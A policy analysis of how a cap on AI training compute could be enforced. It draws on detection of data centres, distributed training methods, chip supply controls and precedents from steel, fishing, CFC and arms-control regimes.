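From above, an AI data centre looks much like a warehouse, except that it has cooling units with large fans, a row of backup generators and an electrical substation nearby. The cooling units are the most useful clue, but they are not always visible. Amazon's standard data centres have no obvious fans outside, yet one can hold tens of thousands of AI chips. Epoch AI expects this design to become less practical as chips are packed more tightly.

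The cooling that smaller sites need is less distinctive. The table combines Koopmanschap and Barten's descriptions with the time each site would need to complete a training run at 40% utilisation.

| H100s | Power | Typical cooling | Time to 10^24 FLOP | Time to 10^25 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.1 MW | Ordinary air-conditioning units; the site fits in a 12-metre container | 289 days | 8 years |
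| 1,000 | 1 MW | Chillers like those on a hotel or supermarket | 29 days | 289 days |
| 10,000 | 10 MW | Cooling towers or a large chiller plant | 3 days | 29 days |

Cooling towers would make the 10,000-chip site conspicuous because the building would be small, at about 2,000 square metres. In the United States, only 3% of commercial buildings under about 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower, compared with 43% of larger ones.

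Joshua Clymer tested whether software could recognise data centres in satellite images. The software found every site in the sample above 10 MW and missed all four smaller ones, which had capacities of 0.5, 0.5, 1.2 and 3.2 MW.

Four sites are too few to show that small data centres cannot be detected. A classifier that finds half of them would miss all four one time in 16. The test also included no sites between 3.2 and 10 MW, so the software could start to fail anywhere in that range. Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that their 10 MW figure comes from a single analysis and that intelligence agencies may do better.

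Inspectors could also search electricity records for hidden sites, but a steady 10 MW load could come from a factory, a large hospital or a Bitcoin mine. The United States alone has at least 137 cryptocurrency mines. Grid records also miss sites that generate their own power, as happened during China's Bitcoin ban. Ansari found no published estimate of how often power-based detection raises a false alarm, so it is unclear how many innocent sites inspectors would have to visit.

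Thermal images show whether a site is running. In December 2025 the satellite company SatVu (2025) published a thermal image of a Bitcoin mine in Texas, detailed enough to show activity in its cooling systems and substations. Such images would help inspectors check that a site is switched off when it is supposed to be. Inspectors could not use them to tell whether a running site was mining or training a model, since both produce heat.

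### What a hidden site could do

All these tests involve data centres that nobody was trying to hide. Koopmanschap and Barten think that inspectors could not rule out a hidden site of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents, but that one near the upper end would be difficult to conceal.

Even the lower end is enough for a large training run. 10,000 H100s reach 10^25 FLOP in about 29 days, as the table shows, or about 15 with faster 8-bit arithmetic. A site with 100,000 could reach 10^26 FLOP in the same time. So a violator could finish the run between annual inspections, or even between monthly ones.

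How much this matters depends on the ceiling. A site with 10,000 H100s would need years to reach the highest proposed ceilings but would pass the draft treaty's ceiling in three days. Enforcing the draft treaty would therefore require finding sites much smaller than those satellites are known to detect, whereas searching only for large sites might be enough for the higher ceilings. Scher and Thiergart similarly thought that looking for data centres might work if only those with more than 50,000 chips mattered.

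Because newer chips do more computing per megawatt, the sites that satellites miss will have more computing capacity. Epoch AI's *Google Omaha* estimates that one Google site in Nebraska has 199,000 H100-equivalents on 237 MW, and projects 904,000 on 395 MW by late 2028. Each 10 MW would then support about 23,000 H100-equivalents, up from about 8,400.

### Training across several sites

A hidden project can be spread across several buildings. Ordinary training needs fast links because the chips exchange results after every step. According to *Agora* (2026), a paper on training over the internet, ordinary training also relies on identical chips and hardware that rarely fails.

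A method called DiLoCo reduces the need for fast connections between sites. Each site trains its own copy of the model for many steps, then the sites combine their changes and start again from the same version. According to Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025), researchers have let the copies run for up to 500 steps between exchanges with only a small loss of quality. That cuts the data the sites must send by a factor of 500.

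Training this way wastes computing because the copies of the model drift apart between exchanges. A run split among eight sites needs 1.5 times as much computing as it would at one site, so a run that takes 29 days in one place would take about 43 days with the same chips divided among eight. Epoch AI roughly extrapolates that 10,000 sites would need six times as much computing as a single site.

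Large companies have trained single models across several data centres for some time. Google trained its first Gemini model in more than one, according to Transformer's *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare — yet*. NVIDIA has trained a 340-billion-parameter model at two sites about 1,000 kilometres apart.

Google DeepMind has since made the method less sensitive to failures. *Decoupled DiLoCo* (Douillard, 2026) describes a version that does not need every chip to be closely synchronised. DeepMind used it to train a 12-billion-parameter model across four American regions, over connections of 2 to 5 gigabits a second. *Google's Decoupled DiLoCo Redefines Distributed AI Training* (Dicki, 2026) reports that this was more than 20 times faster than conventional synchronisation. NeuronFeed's *Google DeepMind unveils Decoupled DiLoCo for distributed AI training* reports that training kept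 88% of its efficiency in a simulation of 1.2 million chips with frequent failures, compared with 27% for the standard method.

A model with twelve billion parameters is small for a leading company. In *Google DiLoCo Seeks to Tap Idle Compute*, Miller (2026) expects such methods to supplement the largest clusters, not replace them. Linking big data centres also does little to hide them. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI’s power problem?* describes a 10-gigawatt training run divided among a dozen sites. Each would average more than 800 MW, about 80 times the size that Clymer's software could recognise.

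Small sites linked by the public internet are a bigger problem for inspectors. By the end of 2025, small companies and volunteers had trained models this way with up to 6 × 10^23 FLOP. That was about a thousandth of the compute used for the leading models, but well above the level at which the draft treaty would require approval. The compute used in the largest of these runs was growing about 20-fold a year, compared with fivefold for frontier models, so at those rates they would catch up in five or six years. Epoch AI doubts that they will, mainly because the organisers would struggle to gather enough chips.

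A government that already had a large hidden stock of chips would not face that difficulty. Rahman (2026) estimates in *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* that a 10^25-FLOP run over ordinary internet connections would cost about three times as much as one in a single data centre, and recommends chip tracking, whistleblowing and forensic accounting to detect such runs. Tripling the cost would deter many companies, but probably not a government that considered the model vital to its security.

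Reinforcement learning is easier to spread out than initial training because separate machines can generate attempts at a task without waiting for one another. The company Prime Intellect coordinated more than 800 groups of machines to improve a model with 32 billion parameters.

These methods strengthen the case for tracking chips instead of searching for buildings. Ten small sites may be harder to find than one large one, but a registry would show the same number of chips missing either way. The methods also weaken one of Scher and Thiergart's ideas for declared sites, giving groups of chips external connections fast enough to answer users but too slow for training. Those connections would have to be even slower to prevent training that exchanges less data.

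### Whistleblowers and intelligence agencies

People can reveal a hidden site that satellites miss. Baker and colleagues treat satellite images as only a supplement to other methods, because a determined government can hide a site from satellites. But hiding a data centre usually involves more people. To build one underwater, for example, a government might have to hire one of the few companies that know how, and an employee could reveal the project.

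A whistleblower programme could begin sooner than most technical checks. Baker and colleagues suggest letting employees confidentially see some of what their employer has declared, so they can recognise false statements. Regular in-person meetings with inspectors would make employees harder to silence, and inspectors could offer them anonymity and rewards. Employees who did not intend to reveal anything might still contradict one another in interviews.

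Large AI projects have had many potential witnesses. OpenAI listed 287 contributors to GPT-4 and Google listed 1,254 to Gemini, and those lists probably leave out many of the people who build and maintain the data centres. If 300 people knew about a violation and each had an independent 1% chance of reporting it, there would be a 95% chance that at least one would. With 30 people, the chance would be 26%.

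A government would also choose people it trusted and watch them closely, so the real chances could be much lower. AI agents also reduce the number of people needed. Baker and colleagues suggest that developers could be required to train these agents to refuse to help with violations and to report them, though someone could remove that training.

National intelligence agencies can use informants, intercepted messages and hacking without the suspected country's permission. They have often told the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites, about violations. Other governments may find such evidence hard to check, especially if the intelligence agency will not say how it got it, so inspectors would still need the right to visit suspected sites.

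## Which enforcement methods carry over to compute and which fail

A government that capped AI compute would face the same four tasks as the regulators of steel, fishing boats, CFCs and Bitcoin mines. The table's last row adds the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues.

| Case | Baseline | Measure | Verification | Punishment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| China's steel closures | Listed capacity, including idle furnaces | Furnace size, converted to tonnes | Provinces, with central spot checks | Less money for provinces; vague penalties for companies |
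| Europe's steel quotas | Each company's best months in three years | Tonnes produced | Commission inspectors, using several sets of records | Fines per tonne; loss of subsidies |
| EU fishing fleet | National ceilings, which became looser than the fleet itself | Tonnage and engine power | National authorities, mostly on paper | Penalties from national governments |
| CFCs | Past production, falling to zero | Tonnes of gas | Government reports, checks on paid closures, air samples | Withheld payments, trade sanctions, small fines |
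| China's Bitcoin ban | None, because the ban was total | Electricity use and internet connections | Power companies and local officials | Loss of power; surcharges |
| Draft AI treaty | None, because one ceiling applies to everyone | FLOP and H100-equivalents | American and Chinese inspectors | Diplomatic pressure, sanctions, disruption of the project |

Baselines may be easier to handle for AI than they were for steel. European steelmakers gained from generous baselines because the Commission measured their cuts from them, but a total ban needs no baseline, and neither does a single ceiling for everyone. The problem returns if each country has to give up a share of its chips, since a country that starts with more can keep more. Even a fixed ceiling gives governments a reason to buy early. Barnett (2026) warns in *The Closing Window* that governments expecting a ban might stockpile chips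 so that they have unmonitored ones afterwards.

### Counting idle chips

China's provinces could meet their steel targets by closing furnaces that were already idle, because the targets were in tonnes of capacity. To credit only the closure of working plants, a regulator needs reliable records of each plant's production, like those the European Commission demanded from steelmakers. Cloud companies' billing records, which Ansari considers usable now, could provide this information for rented chips, but they do not cover companies that run their own chips.

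Making a chip look busy is also much cheaper than making a furnace look busy. A steelmaker has to buy ore and find a buyer for the steel. An H100 drawing 1.3 kilowatts can run pointless calculations for a month on about $94 of electricity, at 10 cents a kilowatt-hour. An inspector would therefore need to know what the chips were doing before giving credit for retiring them.

Idle chips should still count towards the limit, because their owner can put them to work within minutes. But giving them up should not count as a cut in working capacity.

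### A worked example: retiring 200,000 chips

Suppose a country declares 1,000,000 H100-equivalents, retires 200,000 of them and reports a 20% cut. Greenpeace reported that 73% of the steel capacity China closed in 2016 was already idle. If the same share of the retired chips were idle, the country's working capacity would fall by only 54,000 H100-equivalents. The idle share would probably be lower for AI chips because they are in such demand, but owners would choose which chips to give up and would start with the ones they used least.

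Now add 100,000 chips that the country never declared, a tenth of the roughly one million that Koopmanschap and Barten think would remain unaccounted for worldwide. Finally, suppose that a year of better algorithms cuts the compute needed for any given ability by two-thirds. The table assumes that all the other chips, declared and undeclared, are in use.

| | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
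| Declared chips | 1,000,000 | 800,000 | −20% |
| Declared chips in use | 854,000 | 800,000 | −6% |
| All chips in use, including undeclared | 954,000 | 900,000 | −6% |
| The same chips, adjusted for a year of better algorithms | 954,000 | 2,700,000 | +183% |

The country has given up a fifth of its declared chips, and it can use the rest to train models that would have needed 2.7 million chips a year earlier.

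To stay at its starting level, the country would have to cut its working chips to 318,000 after one year and 106,000 after two. If the 100,000 hidden chips keep running, it could run only 218,000 declared chips after the first year and 6,000 after the second. During the third year, the hidden chips alone would exceed the limit.

The speed of progress is uncertain. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives a range of two- to sixfold a year, while Barnett cites estimates from three- to sixtyfold. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) measures models on a common scale of ability and estimates that a fixed amount of training compute yields 0.1 to 1.6 units more each year, with a median of about 0.4. But even twofold progress would leave the country in the example with the equivalent of 1.8 million chips.

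A cap that stopped training runs from growing might also hold back some gains in algorithmic efficiency. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) attributes most of the gains between 2017 and 2023 to two changes that help large training runs more than small ones: the switch to transformers and a better balance between model size and the amount of data.

The fixed limits on fishing boats failed in the same way, but far more slowly. A boat's catching power takes about 37 years to triple if it grows 3% a year. Sastry and colleagues recommend reviewing compute controls at least once a year, but if progress is threefold a year, a limit would be three times too loose after one year. A ceiling on compute therefore fails unless it falls automatically or governments also restrict research.

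### Measuring hardware and paying to destroy it

Measuring a boat's propeller shaft worked better than reading its certificate because the owner could adjust the engine after certification. Chips are easier to check because their top speed depends mainly on their design. An inspector who has identified a chip and confirmed that it is real knows roughly how much computing it can do.

Some proposals would give up this advantage. Ansari describes "offline licensing", in which a chip drops to 1% of its normal performance when its licence expires. Like a derated engine, the chip could still do far more than it is permitted to. Defeating the lock would increase its performance a hundredfold, whereas reversing the adjustment to the fishing-boat engine described earlier adds 84%.

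Physical measurement is much better at showing how much computing a site does than what the computing is for, so it suits a cap on chips better than a limit on training runs.

Paying owners to destroy equipment reduces capacity permanently if an inspector can confirm the destruction and nobody can build a replacement. An inspector can easily confirm that a chip has been shredded, but the chip is also easy to replace. American companies were on course to produce about 26 million H100-equivalents in 2026, so they could replace the 200,000 in the example in less than three days. At the price of $31,000 used earlier, buying those chips would cost $6.2 billion, about 14 times as much as the World Bank's whole CFC programme in China. Owners would also offer their oldest chips first, as owners of fishing boats and furnaces did with their equipment.

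Payments would therefore make sense only alongside a limit on new chips. Al Ramiah and colleagues propose a limit that closely resembles an industrial capacity cap. Chipmakers would need a licence to produce high-performance chips above a set quantity, and inspectors could use methods from the regulation of drug factories.

If governments had chips switched off under inspection instead of destroyed, the owner would lose the income from inference but keep the hardware. Governments may find this easier to accept because they could restart their chips if a rival cheated. But the ability to restart chips also makes switching them off weaker protection than destroying them. Chinese steelmakers, for example, restarted 54 million tonnes of idle capacity in a year.

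### Controlling the supply of chips

China's control of carbon tetrachloride relied on three conditions: few companies made it, CFC-11 producers could not easily do without it, and making CFC-11 used it up. AI chips meet the first condition better than most dangerous goods. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, notes that each of the goods controlled by the main nuclear export group has 6 to 59 manufacturers, whereas many steps in making AI chips have only one to three. Chips also meet the second condition, because developers of leading models cannot do without them.

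Training does not use up chips, so a hidden data centre can keep running for years without another delivery, whereas a hidden CFC plant stops when its carbon tetrachloride runs out. Sastry and colleagues compare chips to uranium because both are hard to produce and open to regulation, but they acknowledge that a chip is more like a centrifuge, the machine that enriches uranium. Controlling the supply of chips would limit growth in compute almost immediately but do little about the chips that companies already own.

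Denying a country chips also gives it a reason to make its own. Sastry and colleagues warned in 2024 that this could eventually create a separate supply chain outside American control, and Huawei is now China's largest source of AI computing power. Barnett proposes restricting exports of manufacturing equipment to slow the spread of chipmaking. The proposal would also encourage small buyers to rent computing instead of owning chips, which would keep more of the hardware in large data centres that inspectors can find.

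Controlling supply is also the best way to deal with relocation. Bitcoin miners shipped their machines out of China, and AI developers can move even more easily because they can rent chips abroad. A national cap would therefore push much of the work elsewhere. The Montreal Protocol dealt with this problem by stopping members from trading CFCs with non-members. Belfield similarly proposes that a country could import advanced chips only if an international agency had certified its rules on frontier AI. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues would also restrict cloud access for countries that stayed outside it, according to Koopmanschap and Barten.

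Controlling the chip supply would put strong pressure on a country like Malaysia, which needs foreign chips, but much less on China, which makes its own, and almost none on the United States, whose companies design most of the world's advanced chips. Supply control can keep computing from moving to smaller countries to escape a cap, but only after the United States and China, the two largest AI powers, have accepted the cap.

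### Choosing inspectors and punishments

A useful enforcer needs both independence from the companies it inspects and leverage over them. European steel inspectors did not depend on the mills they visited, while Chinese provincial officials often did. The European Commission could also withhold approval for subsidies that steel companies badly needed.

A national AI regulator may have neither. Like a province with a large steelworks, a government that sees AI as the key to its economy and its army may not want to find violations by its own companies. American inspectors would be keen to find an illegal Chinese training run, and Chinese inspectors an American one, so the draft treaty's joint inspections are a better design than asking each country to check itself. But rivals also have a reason to make false accusations and to steal what they see.

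Leverage over companies is easier to find. A fine has to exceed the profit from cheating, which may be enormous for the first company to build a much better model. Losing access to new chips would hurt more, and Belfield proposes making that access depend on compliance. As with the Commission's control of steel subsidies, the regulator could withhold something the company needs for future business.

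There is no comparable hold over a government with its own chip industry. Barnett thinks extreme cases might require military force and that leaders might be unwilling to threaten it. But leaders frightened enough to restrain their own companies would probably also be willing to act against others.

### Looking for signs of hidden training

Scientists detected illegal CFC-11 production because the gas escapes and winds carry it to distant instruments. Illegal AI training has no equally reliable sign, since many other activities also produce heat and use electricity. Koopmanschap and Barten add that intercepted communications and ground-based sensors rely on signals that a careful operator can suppress.

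Internet traffic might reveal a training run split among several sites, and Barnett suggests that internet providers could look for suspicious patterns. These patterns can be faint. Ansari gives the example of INTELLECT-1, a model trained over the internet by machines that exchanged results only once every 38 minutes.

The closest equivalent to air sampling may be testing finished models. If a company sells access to a model far better than training within the cap could produce, outsiders can test it and ask how the company made it. But they can do this only after training is over, and they can't test a model that its developer uses in secret.

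Small hidden sites are a serious weakness. Training BLOOM, an open language model, took about 5.8 × 10^23 FLOP. It used about 3,600 kilowatt-hours a day, according to Ansari, or an average of 150 kilowatts. Software reliably recognised data centres in satellite images only above 10 megawatts, about 67 times as much. Ansari also cites a calculation that someone could in theory disguise BLOOM's training as 58 separate jobs of 10^22 FLOP, the size above which the draft treaty requires approval.

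Illegal training also does more lasting damage than most industrial cheating. A hidden furnace adds only the steel it makes, so a cap can still work if inspectors miss a few. An illegal training run produces a file that anyone who has it can copy. Barnett puts the largest open models at about one terabyte, small enough for a portable drive. A model that took 10,000 or 100,000 chips to train can then run on a few, and nobody knows how to prove that every copy is gone. Inspectors who found 95% of hidden capacity would have done very well in the steel industry, but in AI the rest could include a cluster that trains such a model.

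### When permitted work looks like forbidden work

Induction furnaces could make legal castings or illegal steel, and carbon tetrachloride could be turned into a legal refrigerant or the banned CFC-11. Officials tracked the material to its buyer or checked what a plant was making. Both methods work because steel and chemicals leave the factory as physical products.

Inspectors cannot check a data centre's products in the same way, because answers to customers and results from a training run both leave the building as data, usually encrypted. Some forbidden work also uses little compute compared with permitted work. Ansari reports that fine-tuning a model typically takes less than 1% of its original training compute, which makes it impractical for regulators to track.

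A cap on all AI chips avoids the problem but also cuts useful inference. If a government wants to keep that inference, inspectors have to look much more closely at the work the chips do, and companies and armies have good reasons to refuse such inspections.

### How governable is compute?

Sastry and colleagues make the best-known case that governments can control compute. Their reasons are that compute is detectable, excludable (whoever holds a chip can keep others from using it), quantifiable and made by few suppliers.

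The historical cases support much of this. Compute is easier to measure than a fishing boat's catching power, and its suppliers are more concentrated than carbon tetrachloride producers. A rule can also exempt most of the chip industry. Sastry and colleagues estimate that data-centre AI chips made up less than 1% of high-end chips in 2022, and fewer than one in 400,000 chips overall.

But the four properties describe the hardware, not how it is used. Sastry and colleagues acknowledge this and add that some data centres may be underground or inside other industrial buildings. They also accept that compute becomes harder to govern each year as training gets cheaper and easier to spread out.

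Their answer to this last problem is that the most capable models will still need the most compute, so a few large companies will stay at the frontier and regulators can watch them. This is a good argument for rules aimed at whoever is ahead, but not for a ceiling meant to keep everyone below a fixed level of ability, because more companies can reach that level every year.

Ansari thinks the strongest sceptical argument is Mueller's. Mueller argues that AI compute is "just distributed computing", so governing it would require controlling all such computing, which is unrealistic. That goes too far for now, since leading models still depend on a small class of chips in large clusters. The argument would be much more convincing if developers could train dangerous models on ordinary computers spread across the internet. Ansari thinks large training runs could stop being physically detectable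 within a decade if methods for doing this keep improving.

### When inspections reveal too much

Countries may also object to inspections because they expose secrets, and better detection technology does not necessarily solve this problem. Coe and Vaynman argue in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (2019) that inspections thorough enough to prove compliance may reveal enough other information to make the inspected country less safe. If no level of inspection is both convincing and safe, the two sides will not reach a deal, even when both would gain from one.

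They set this out in a model of two countries, one of which could arm in secret. Without inspections, a deal can hold only if cheating costs the cheat at least as much as it gains on average. Leaving out the discount on future benefits, the condition is:

[λ + τ(1 − λ)] × S ≥ λG − k

Here λ is the chance that a secret project succeeds in a given period, and τ is the chance that the other side detects a project that has not yet succeeded. S is the benefit from the deal that the cheat would lose, G is what it would gain from success, and k is the cost of the project.

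Suppose λ is 10%, S is 10, G is 40 and k is 1. The expected gain from cheating is 3. If the chance of detection, τ, is 20%, the expected loss is 2.8, so cheating is worthwhile. At 30%, the expected loss rises to 3.7 and the deal can hold. Inspections help by raising τ, but they can also give the inspecting country military information that tempts it to abandon the deal.

Coe and Vaynman assume that a secret project has only a small chance of succeeding in any one period, which gives the other side time to react. AI training may not leave that time, because a hidden site with 10,000 H100s could pass the draft treaty's ceiling in three days. If the chance of success per period (λ) rises to 50% in the example, the expected gain from cheating is 19, while the loss is only 10 even if detection is certain. These numbers are illustrative, but detecting fast cheating may not be enough to deter it.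 Governments may also have to keep chips away from potential cheats or make the punishment much harsher.

History gives the argument some support. Coe and Vaynman conclude that Iraq obstructed weapons inspectors after the 1991 Gulf War because it feared the United States would use what they learned to help overthrow Saddam Hussein, not because it was hiding weapons. Britain resisted broad arms inspections between the world wars for fear of revealing its military weaknesses. Most Cold War agreements covered weapons that each side could monitor from outside.

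For AI, the objection applies mainly to checking what chips do, since counting them reveals far less. Sastry and colleagues point to a nuclear precedent for limiting what such checks reveal. "Information barriers" confirm facts about a warhead without revealing its design. Baker and colleagues describe similar pass-or-fail checks for AI models.

### Industrial policy or arms control?

These problems suggest that arms control may be a better precedent than industrial policy. China could order its provinces to close steel mills, and the European Commission could fine Klöckner. Nobody has that authority over both the United States and China. Steelmakers cheat for money, so a regulator can try to make cheating unprofitable, but a government that expects AI to decide future wars may accept almost any financial penalty.

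A treaty would still need industrial enforcement, because each government would have to make its own companies declare their chips, keep records and stop illegal work. Ansari recommends different security standards for companies and governments. To control companies, a lock on a chip only has to make cheating more expensive than compliance. Governments have specialised laboratories that can break into almost any chip, so locks should instead ensure that tampering leaves evidence inspectors can find.

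Arms control is an encouraging precedent only in some respects. *Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe, 2023) compares 24 military technologies by how easily inspectors can distinguish military from civilian uses and how widely armies and businesses use the technology. Governments managed to limit both nuclear plants and warships. Nuclear plants can serve either military or civilian purposes, but they have few other uses, so inspections reveal little about the rest of a country's forces. Warships were part of a much larger shipping industry, but their guns and armour made them easy to recognise.

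Military and civilian AI systems look alike, and both armies and businesses are likely to use AI for nearly everything. Vaynman and Volpe therefore put AI in a "dead zone" where they expect traditional arms control to fail.

Their pessimism applies most clearly to software and its uses. Large clusters of AI chips are more like warships, because they are expensive and hard to build in secret. The naval treaties of 1922 and 1930 limited the tonnage of battleships and aircraft carriers, and governments relied on their own intelligence to check compliance. The treaties capped capacity using a proxy measure, much like the EU's later limits on fishing boats. A cap on very large clusters could work similarly, although Barnett warns that governments may refuse to open military data centres to inspectors. A low ceiling on training runs is closer to the dead zone, because inspectors would have to find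 small sites and examine what the chips are doing.

Arms control is rare but possible. Barnett cites the START nuclear treaties, under which Washington and Moscow accepted intrusive inspections despite deep distrust. A commentary in War on the Rocks finds that countries have reached agreements in tense periods as well as calm ones. Vaynman's *Enemies in Agreement* (2026) suggests, according to New Books Network's summary, that uncertainty caused by a change of leader or social unrest can make a deal between rivals possible.

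Vaynman and Volpe suggest that governments could regulate what countries do with AI instead of what they possess. This would need less inspection, but governments could respond only after the harm had happened. The approach may suit rules on how armies use AI in combat, but not a training ceiling, which is meant to prevent dangerous models from being built.
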